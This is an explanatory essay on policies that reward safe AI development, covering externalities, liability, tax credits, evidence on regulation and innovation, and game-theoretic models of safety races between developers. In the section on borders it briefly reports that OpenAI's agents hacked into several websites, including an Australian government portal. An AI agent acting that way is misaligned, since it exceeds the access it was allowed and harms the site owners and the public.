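# Policies that reward safe AI development, and international cooperation on AI safety

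## What are these policies meant to do?

Policies that reward safe artificial intelligence (AI) development make it worthwhile for companies to reduce the risks of the systems they build. Examples include tax credits for safety research and government contracts open only to suppliers that pass a safety test. Governments use these policies because they hope for the medicines, scientific results and economic growth that AI could bring, and also expect AI companies to take responsibility for the damage it could do.

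Most of the debate concerns a small group of companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose AI systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce, and frontier models as the most capable of these. Its examples from March 2025 include models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. A company that trains frontier models is a frontier developer. Its safety responsibility is the duty, legal or self-imposed, to find out what harm a model could do, take reasonable steps to prevent it, and answer for it if it happens. Harm includes the results of both accidents and deliberate misuse, as in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies. An incentive is anything that changes the benefits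 or drawbacks of a choice for the person who makes it.

Experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and the public is divided too. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 percent described themselves as worried or pessimistic about generative AI, and 38 percent as optimistic or excited.

### Who pays for safety work, and who gains from it

Developers have some reason to make their products safe even without government intervention. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI. Those companies bear costs when the AI misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly argues that developers work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact, because a developer that eliminated it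 would win customers.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, doubts that the same pressure works for rare catastrophes. A precaution against an accident that may never happen wins few customers, and a start-up that must show investors fast growth cannot wait for the payoff. Much of the loss would also fall on people who never bought the product. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, gives the example of a system that lets someone make intimate images of a person without that person's consent. The product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. The incentive to prevent harm is weakest where the harm is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies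 the same reasoning to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision: a firm that deploys unchecked agents keeps the profit and passes the wider risk on to everyone else.

A separate problem is that a developer's safety research can also benefit its rivals. If a developer spends a year finding a way to detect deception in its models and then publishes the method, its competitors can use it the next day for free. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the "appropriability problem", because the developer cannot appropriate, or capture, the full value of its discovery. It could keep the method secret to keep its advantage, but then everyone else's models would be less safe than they could be. According to Trout, developers have refined established training techniques extensively, while research into new approaches has high upfront costs and benefits the whole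 industry. The market therefore probably supplies too little of this exploratory research.

A law that makes developers pay for harm from their own models addresses the externality, but it does not reward a discovery that makes a competitor's models safer. Grants, tax credits and patents can reward such discoveries.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, estimates that developers spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe. That gap alone does not prove that developers spend too little on safety, since nobody knows the right ratio and much safety work overlaps with ordinary product quality. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new safety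 team in 2023 and disbanded the team less than a year later. Arbel puts the share the team received at 1 to 2 percent. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. All this is anecdote and opinion, some of it from people arguing for a particular remedy, but none of it suggests that developers overspend on safety. Competition also discourages spending on safety, since a developer that holds a model back for more tests can lose customers to a less careful one. The result can be a safety race, in which each competitor gains by spending less on safety though all would prefer that none did.

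### Four ways to change the decision

A government can pay for safe practice, through grants, prizes or tax credits.

A policy can make developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability, the legal duty to compensate those harmed, applies after the harm occurs. A corrective tax, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, applies in advance. It adds the estimated cost to outsiders to the price of an activity, so that people do less of it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if the estimate is too low, the tax does not cover all of the harm.

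These policies can reduce some of the legal burden on those who act safely. One example is a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a party from a claim or penalty if the party has met stated conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a version in which a company faces a smaller penalty or none if it discovers a violation through regular audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases.

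Governments can also attach safety conditions to something developers want, such as a public contract, computing power or permission to release a model. They already control access to computing power for other purposes. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on export licences for advanced AI chips that covers data centre operators in five countries and aims to keep China from using computing power abroad, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

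These methods differ in who pays for them. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, fines and audits raise safety spending without new public money, but they cut the profits from AI and so may slow its adoption. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, and taxpayers cover the cost. The model assumes that all firms are alike, so it leaves out small developers, whom a fine or an audit might ruin. The methods also differ in legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares policy in seven countries and the European Union and warns that one kind of instrument can't simply stand in for another. A law may impose a duty and let officials work out the details afterwards, while voluntary guidance may describe a practice more fully, but nobody is punished for ignoring it.

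### A worked example

Suppose a safety measure costs a developer $10 million and lowers expected losses by $4 million for the developer and $20 million for outsiders. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so the $20 million could come from a two-percentage-point cut in the chance of an accident that does $1 billion of damage to outsiders.

Society as a whole gains 4 + 20 − 10 = $14 million from the measure. The developer counts only its own $4 million benefit and $10 million cost, a loss of $6 million, so it declines. Any policy that makes adopting the measure worth over $6 million more to the developer reverses that decision.

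| Policy | Smallest size that changes the decision | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Just over $6 million, or 60 percent of the cost | The cost of the measure, its value to the developer, and whether the work took place |
| Liability | Just over 30 percent of outsiders' losses | How much harm occurred and who caused it |
| Conditional contract | Just over $6 million of extra profit | What the developer would earn without the contract, and whether it meets the condition |
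| Legal relief | Just over $6 million of burden lifted | The cost of the burden to the developer, and the protection that outsiders lose |

Setting the credit is difficult because the developer knows its costs better than any official does and has reason to overstate them. The regulator could avoid estimating those costs by offering the full $20 million that outsiders gain. Every developer with costs below $24 million would then accept, which is the right outcome for society, but the public would pay this developer $14 million more than it needed.

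Checking the work is even harder. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that safety research is difficult to tell apart from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Honest safety research can also make models more powerful. The $10 million covers more than wages. In Gan's model, safety research, capability research and paying customers compete for the same chips, so the cost includes the sales or time a developer loses by moving chips to safety work.

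Liability requires officials to know less. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has reason to spend $10 million on precautions that prevent $24 million of harm, even if no regulator knows either figure in advance. In Trout's ideal case, everyone is rational and well informed and the courts work properly, so companies take precautions up to the point where one more dollar of care prevents just one dollar of harm.

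The example departs from the ideal if the developer has only $200 million in assets, because a $1 billion accident can then cost it no more than $200 million. Two percent of that is $4 million, which brings the developer's total benefit from the safety measure to $8 million, so it still declines the measure.

The developer may also disagree about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) analyses a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about harm to outsiders, and a regulator that cannot see what the developer believes. If the developer thinks the measure cuts the chance of an accident by half a percentage point instead of two, it expects to save only $5 million in liability and $4 million of its own. It therefore declines the measure, even though it would be liable for all the damage. A tax set in advance from the regulator's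 own estimate can correct the decision to release a model, but in the paper's analysis it may encourage too much experimentation beforehand. The paper concludes that the regulator should control release directly, by approving the system or requiring a limited trial, and then use the results to decide whether it may stay on the market. Permission then becomes the developer's incentive, but much depends on the regulator's own judgement of the risk.

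A government contract benefits a developer through the profit it earns. At a margin of 10 percent, the contract has to bring in more than $60 million of revenue to be worth $6 million. Only profit that the developer would not have earned otherwise counts. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic states that demand for computing power has historically exceeded what it had available. A developer in that position has to turn other customers away to serve the government, so the profit it would have made from them has to be subtracted. Contracts give no incentive to developers with no interest in government work.

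Legal relief has value only if it removes an existing burden, so a company that expects no lawsuits gains nothing from protection against them. If that burden protected people outside the company, their losses from removing it must be subtracted from the $14 million.

### Why borders matter

The example so far assumes one government that cares about everyone affected. Suppose instead that $15 million of the $20 million saving goes to people abroad. A government that counts only its own residents would count $9 million in benefits against a cost of $10 million, so it would have no reason to act, even though the world would gain $14 million if it did. Harm from AI does cross borders. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal.

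Governments also fear that imposing duties on domestic developers will help foreign rivals. A law requiring the measure would cost the domestic developer a net $6 million that a foreign competitor need not spend. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that American policymakers believe they must either regulate AI and lose ground to China or race ahead and risk disaster. A credit appeals to these policymakers because it shifts the $6 million cost from the developer to the taxpayer. Firms may also relocate to escape strict rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls regulatory arbitrage. An agreement between states would ease both worries, but negotiations can be slow, and governments would give up some sovereignty and have less room to try different rules and see which work.

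There are roughly three views on what to do. Some people put speed first and see regulation as the greater danger. US President Donald Trump sided with them at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Business Standard reported that he rejected "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News reported a narrower rejection of "globalist regulation". Others want binding duties because they doubt that companies will give up profit or time unless the law requires it. They can point to the European Union's AI Act, which, as Prabhakar and colleagues explain, places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models and adds more for those whose models pose systemic risk. Those who favour rewards, such as Arbel with the idea of "catalytic regulation", think that credits, public purchasing and prestige can win support where mandates cannot.

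Governments do not fit neatly into these categories. At the Shenzhen meeting, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that Trump also told the summit that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, and that seven weeks earlier he had published a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments signed by six US companies.

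## Does safety regulation slow AI innovation?

Governments that put speed first assume that safety rules slow innovation enough to matter. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on federal agencies to remove rules that hold back AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) treats his remark as typical of the period.

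Safety regulation can slow AI innovation by taking money and staff away from research, delaying products, or making profits so uncertain that investors stay away. But it can also change what kind of technology people develop. For example, a law that moves researchers from making a model more persuasive to making it harder to misuse may not change the overall rate of innovation.

### Evidence that rules are costly

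Some of the most careful evidence comes from French labour law, which places many extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses this threshold to measure regulation's effect. A firm with 49 employees that invents something successful may have to hire more people to meet demand, and would then take on the extra duties. A firm with 20 employees can grow for a while before the duties apply, and a firm with 200 already has them. If regulation discourages innovation, the effect should be clearest in firms with just under 50 employees.

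Aghion and colleagues studied more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, using patent applications to measure innovation, according to ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank. They found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below the threshold. Growing demand normally leads firms to innovate more, but it had much less effect on firms just below the threshold.

Aghion and colleagues fitted an economic model to these data and estimated that the rules reduce innovation in the whole economy by about 5.4 percent. They also found that the harm was confined to incremental innovation, because a small improvement may not earn enough to cover the cost of crossing the threshold, while a breakthrough can. The rules therefore shifted innovation towards more radical inventions, which tended to save labour.

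Frontier developers are far larger than these firms. An AI law that applies above a certain amount of revenue or computing power could discourage innovation in the same way at a company just below the threshold. A developer well above the threshold must comply whether or not it invents anything new, so this mechanism gives it no reason to innovate less. The 5.4 percent estimate is for French labour law, and there is no good way to convert it into an estimate for AI.

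The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a closer comparison because it covers digital products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect on 25 May 2018, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

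The loss of existing apps probably mattered little, since developers have most reason to withdraw apps that few people use. The loss of new apps could matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by nearly the same proportion as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the smaller choice of apps would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32 percent. This figure leaves out privacy benefits that users do not notice. Apps also became less intrusive after the law, though that trend had started earlier.

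Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google caused much of the disappearance of apps. In December 2017 Google announced new technical requirements for apps, then removed outdated ones in the first large clean-up of its store. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in one day, more than a month before the privacy law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, much as it had before.

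The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also roughly halved in Apple's store. Entry to both stores began to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the market was maturing. The law applies to any company that processes the data of EU residents, so the researchers had no unaffected group of apps for comparison. But they surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect.

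Venture capital deals in the EU also fell relative to those in the United States after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares deals in the two markets before and after the law. It attributes to the law any change in the EU beyond the change in the United States over the same period, which is valid if the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel. By this measure, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For companies that rely heavily on data, the fall was about 31 percent. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

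Uncertainty seems to explain part of this. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that US investors led 20.63 percent fewer EU deals after the law. EU investors led 12.98 percent fewer, but that drop was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could account for it. Nobody knew exactly what compliance would require, and distant investors found it harder to judge. US investors increasingly joined deals that an EU investor led.

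AI laws may create similar uncertainty if they require "reasonable" precautions and no court has yet ruled on what that means. The effect on start-ups should be smaller if a law covers only frontier models, because most start-ups do not train them. The law may still affect start-ups indirectly, by raising the price of the models they build on or delaying access to them.

Estimates of the cost of complying with AI laws vary with the systems they cover and the interests of whoever produces them. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Commission was arguing for the law, and its estimate covered products such as software that screens job applicants, which are much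 cheaper than frontier models.

Regulation can be very expensive. Abiri, who favours regulation, cites research that puts the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, at over $50 billion a year. Small banks bore a disproportionate share. For a frontier developer, delay may cost more than paperwork. If a model would earn $6 billion a year, holding it back for a month postpones $500 million of revenue.

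### Can regulation increase innovation?

The Porter hypothesis, proposed by the business scholar Michael Porter in the 1990s, holds that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to innovate, and that the gains can offset some or all of the cost of compliance. Economists object that a profit-seeking company should adopt a profitable idea without being required to by law. One reply is that managers avoid risky projects with delayed benefits, and a legal requirement makes them act despite their reluctance.

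The weak version of the hypothesis is that regulation increases innovation, and the strong version is that it also increases productivity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says the evidence on both is inconclusive.

Abiri is more confident, writing that a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation". The cited paper does not support this. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Cohen and Tubb (2018) examined 103 publications on productivity and competitiveness rather than innovation. The studies contained over 2,000 estimates, some positive and some negative, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for countries and regions than for individual firms, which is plausible because a country can gain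 when better firms replace those that cannot cope with a rule.

The figure of 58 matches a different meta-analysis, *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which covered 58 papers and found a positive overall effect, but specifically on green innovation. This is good evidence that environmental rules change the direction of innovation, but weaker evidence about their effect on its rate, since engineers who develop cleaner engines may have stopped working on something else.

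*A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Environmental Regulations and Competitiveness* (2022) is more favourable to the strong version. It combines 30 studies and reports a correlation of 0.168 between regulation and competitiveness. The paper wrongly equates this with 16.8 percent of the variation in competitiveness. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, which is just under 3 percent. The correlation alone also can't show that regulation improves competitiveness, because richer and more competitive countries may choose stricter rules.

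Researchers also disagree about which rules work best. Zhang and colleagues found that flexible regulation, which leaves companies some choice of method, can foster innovation. But Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, reviews some studies that linked non-market rules, such as emission limits, to more green patents. Those studies found no clear link, or a negative one, for taxes and other market-based policies.

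The Porter hypothesis may hold for some AI rules. A security requirement could prompt a developer to find a cheaper way to detect misuse, which its customers would also value. But nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe as reliably as environmental regulators can measure the sulphur dioxide leaving a chimney. A developer might therefore focus on passing the required test instead of reducing the risk.

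Abiri's evidence from drug regulation is about delay. In 1992 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to help pay for reviews, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. After this and later reforms, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 to about 9.9 months, according to figures Abiri cites. Expedited programmes, which more than half of new approvals now use, probably account for some of the fall.

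This suggests that adequate staff and fixed deadlines can remove much of the delay, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a regulator to review AI models. But the comparison is between a slow regulator and a faster one, so it cannot show how many drugs companies would develop under looser rules. Review is also only the last stage, after clinical trials that often take years.

Abiri's remaining examples include regulatory sandboxes for financial firms and California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which Abiri credits with giving rise to Tesla. Tesla is a single success, and mostly an example of innovation changing direction. In a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help the market grow. Abiri presents this as early evidence on AI regulation, although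 the survey was not about AI.

### Would deregulation make a country more secure?

Abiri argues that dropping AI rules would leave a country less secure even if those rules slow AI down. Deregulation makes strategic sense only if the rules delay development enough to matter in the race, the lead gained by dropping them lasts, and being first adds more security than rapid, lightly supervised deployment takes away.

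Abiri doubts that a lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Knowledge spreads when companies release models openly, researchers change jobs and hackers steal it. Still, the ratings measure which answers people prefer, so they may not reflect differences that matter to an army or an intelligence agency. Some strategists also think that the first country to reach a new capability could use it to extend even a short lead.

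Abiri expects the security dangers of unregulated AI to grow over time. It first makes disinformation and cyberattacks cheaper. Within a few years it could help more people make biological weapons, and eventually countries might race to deploy systems that nobody can control. Safeguards include labels that show where a video came from, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and tests of models before release. A country that abandons these safeguards to move faster develops capabilities that its adversaries soon copy, and it is less prepared when those adversaries use them. If its rivals reason the same way, they all give up their safeguards and none gains a lasting lead. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation".

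This argument is a persuasive warning against assuming that faster development brings security. But if AI spreads as fast as Abiri believes, rules on domestic developers cannot keep dangerous models away from adversaries for long either. Abiri cites a Russian intelligence unit that adapted a language model to create fake online accounts. A testing requirement for American companies would do little to prevent that if the unit could use a model from elsewhere. The argument works better for DNA screening, which helps wherever the model was made, and for security rules that make models harder to steal.

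### When is slower progress worth its cost?

If regulation does delay AI, one possible benefit is information. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and they do more damage if the technology is more powerful.

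Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose people initially see a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would have about a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, lowers the 20 percent to about 8 percent. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and speed up as confidence grows.

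Faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. For example, a sector might produce $50 million a year with the old technology and $100 million with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would also cause $150 million of damage a year, and both its output and its damage would grow as it improved. Each year, there would be a 1 percent chance that disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back. The old technology would improve by 1 percent a year, and society would discount the future at 5 percent.

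If the new technology improves by 3 percent a year, getting stuck costs $3,750 million in today's money. This is the sum of 50 ÷ (0.05 − 0.01) = $1,250 million in lost output from the old technology and (150 − 100) ÷ (0.05 − 0.03) = $2,500 million in damage beyond what the new technology produces. The expected loss is 1 percent of the total, or $37.5 million. This is less than the $50 million gained by adopting now, so the sector should adopt. If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year, the damage figure doubles to $5,000 million and the expected loss rises to $62.5 million, so the sector should wait.

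A company that bears only part of the damage a new technology causes will adopt it too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector can correct this. A government that cannot set separate taxes can still improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Much depends on the model's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. In practice, they may discover many harms only through use, in which case they would learn less by waiting. The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same pace however few sectors adopt it. But slower adoption could leave developers with less revenue for research, which would add to the drawbacks of delay.

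In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given the risk of human extinction, which would leave no chance to learn. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. People who already have nearly everything they want gain little from another doubling of their income, but a catastrophe would still kill them.

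A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year, and society decides how many years to run it before stopping for good. Continuing is worthwhile as long as *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) is greater than *δ* × *u*(*c*), where *g* is the growth rate, *c* is income relative to today, *u*(*c*) is well-being at that income, *u*′(*c*) is the well-being that a little more income adds, and *δ* is the annual chance of extinction. The first product is the gain from growth, and the second is the expected loss of life. The table assumes that a year of life is currently worth six times a year's income.

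| Value of extra income | Annual extinction risk | Years of AI use | Final income | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same well-being (*u* = 6 + ln *c*) | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Every doubling adds half as much as the last (*u* = 7 − 1/*c*) | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| Every doubling adds half as much as the last (*u* = 7 − 1/*c*) | 0.5% | 11 | 3 times today's | 5% |

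With the same growth and the same annual risk, one view of income justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other about one in 25. Economists disagree about which view is closer to the truth, so the model cannot determine how fast AI should advance. The calculation also leaves out medical progress and future generations. If AI prevented many deaths, even people with little use for more income might accept a larger risk. Future generations would lose everything in an extinction but would otherwise inherit the benefits of growth.

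In the last row, safety research halves the annual risk. Society can then accept the risk of running AI for 11 years instead of four and a half, and ends up nearly twice as rich as it would have been without the research.

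## Why might competing developers spend too little on safety?

Racing to be first pushes developers to cut precautions, although customer demand for safety can push them to add some. Which pressure is stronger depends mostly on the kind of harm and how much a developer gains by being first.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team receives a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins the race, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

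A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

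Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team also raises the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

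The other two rows of the table come from similar reasoning. In the last row, *Δ* is the leader's capability advantage over the runner-up.

| What each team knows | Safety level (never above 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), if *µ* is below *en* |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *µn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if *µ* is at most *en* − *e* + 1 |
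| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e* for the leader | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*), if *µ* is at least *e* |

Suppose two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose 0.6 and 0.5. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 40 percent. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team has nothing to lose and would drop every precaution to win. To stay ahead, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

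Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, still with *µ* = 1.5, the results are less extreme:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Information raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning with full precautions, so it gives up little by dropping them. This brings weak teams closer to strong ones, which makes each further cut more likely to decide the race, and the strong teams cut back too. In the first column, even a team with the highest possible capability takes no more precautions than the 0.75 it would have chosen without information. The one advantage of public information is that a leader who can see that it is far ahead can be completely safe without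 giving up its lead, which is why public information does slightly better than private information in the middle column.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams, merging them, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gives a team little advantage. Antitrust law may restrict mergers and coordination between companies.

The percentages depend on the chosen values and are not forecasts. But the model shows that developers can take too few precautions even when they would lose everything in a disaster, so the problem does not depend on harm to outsiders. The model leaves out customers and gives developers no way to make a binding promise.

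### A market that pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes an opposite pressure, from customers who pay more for a safer model. In its scenario, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the basic version of the scenario, the provider suffers none of this harm.

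The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each business separately. Each business can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. Its cost per unit is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*, where *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses, *k* is the amount the business adds, *b* reflects how expensive mistakes are, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because general data suits each business less well than its own. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples lower a business's costs as much as 100 of its own, but they help every customer at once.

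Competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because a business with fewer costly mistakes can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. In the model, with five businesses, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a *β* of 1, each business's safety level is about 53 percent above the most profitable level for the industry. Adding competitors does not always increase safety, though, because each business then earns less and has less reason to invest.

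A provider may invest too little in safety because it captures only part of what its customers gain. If a safety measure costs the provider $6 million and saves its customers $10 million, an even split of those savings lets it raise fees by only $5 million, so it doesn't adopt the measure. The customers would be willing to pay the full cost together, but each one negotiates with the provider separately.

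An audit that holds the provider to a minimum level of safety can fix this underspending. Total safety does not fall, even if the businesses respond by cutting their own safety work. A moderate minimum lowers the provider's profit but can still raise the industry's combined profit. A very strict minimum may drive the provider out of the market.

Fines and subsidies can also raise safety spending, but subsidies have to go to the right company. As long as the businesses do their own safety work, they cut it back to offset extra work by the provider, so a modest subsidy to the provider leaves total safety unchanged. In that case, the government should subsidise the businesses. Once they have stopped doing their own safety work, it should subsidise the provider.

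The paper excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that audits work perfectly and that safety training never makes a model less useful. It also leaves out timing, so a careful provider cannot lose a race. In an extension with several providers, they invest the same amount in safety and charge lower fees, but only if customers face switching costs. The model is therefore a good account of why developers try to stop chatbots from giving bad advice, but it offers little reassurance about rare disasters.

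### Can rivals keep each other safe?

Han and co-authors ask what happens when developers can reward, punish or make promises to each other. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced their basic model, in which two developers race for a large prize. Safe work is slower and costs more, but unsafe work may cause a disaster that wipes out the responsible developer's gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has earned more.

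Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work but carries a 50 percent chance of disaster, and two safe developers would each earn 1 per round of work. Two unsafe developers would each earn 0.75, because they finish sooner but keep the prize only half the time, so both would do better if both were safe. But if only one is unsafe, it always reaches the prize first and earns 1.5 on average, while the safe one earns almost nothing.

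If unsafe work is *v* times as fast as safe work, two competing developers do better with safety when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/*v*. But they settle on safety by themselves only when it is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). With *v* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the chance of disaster is between the two thresholds, developers choose unsafe work even though they would all gain from safety.

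In the model, unsafe work counts as useful innovation when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent. This is generous because the calculation includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would want safety at much lower levels of risk.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers who can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but who also slow themselves down by doing so. Such punishment reduces unsafe conduct in the dilemma range even when it slows both developers equally. When it slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses risk-taking at low levels of risk, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

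Rewards, such as sharing staff or knowledge with a safe rival, do not have this drawback. But they work better than punishment only if they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver. In one such example, the giver loses 1.5 units of speed and the recipient gains 3. Even then, developers that give rewards remain rare, because safe developers do better if they accept help without giving any. Han and colleagues recommend rewards while the risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft. Since these rewards come from rivals and raise speed, the finding supports government tax credits only by analogy.

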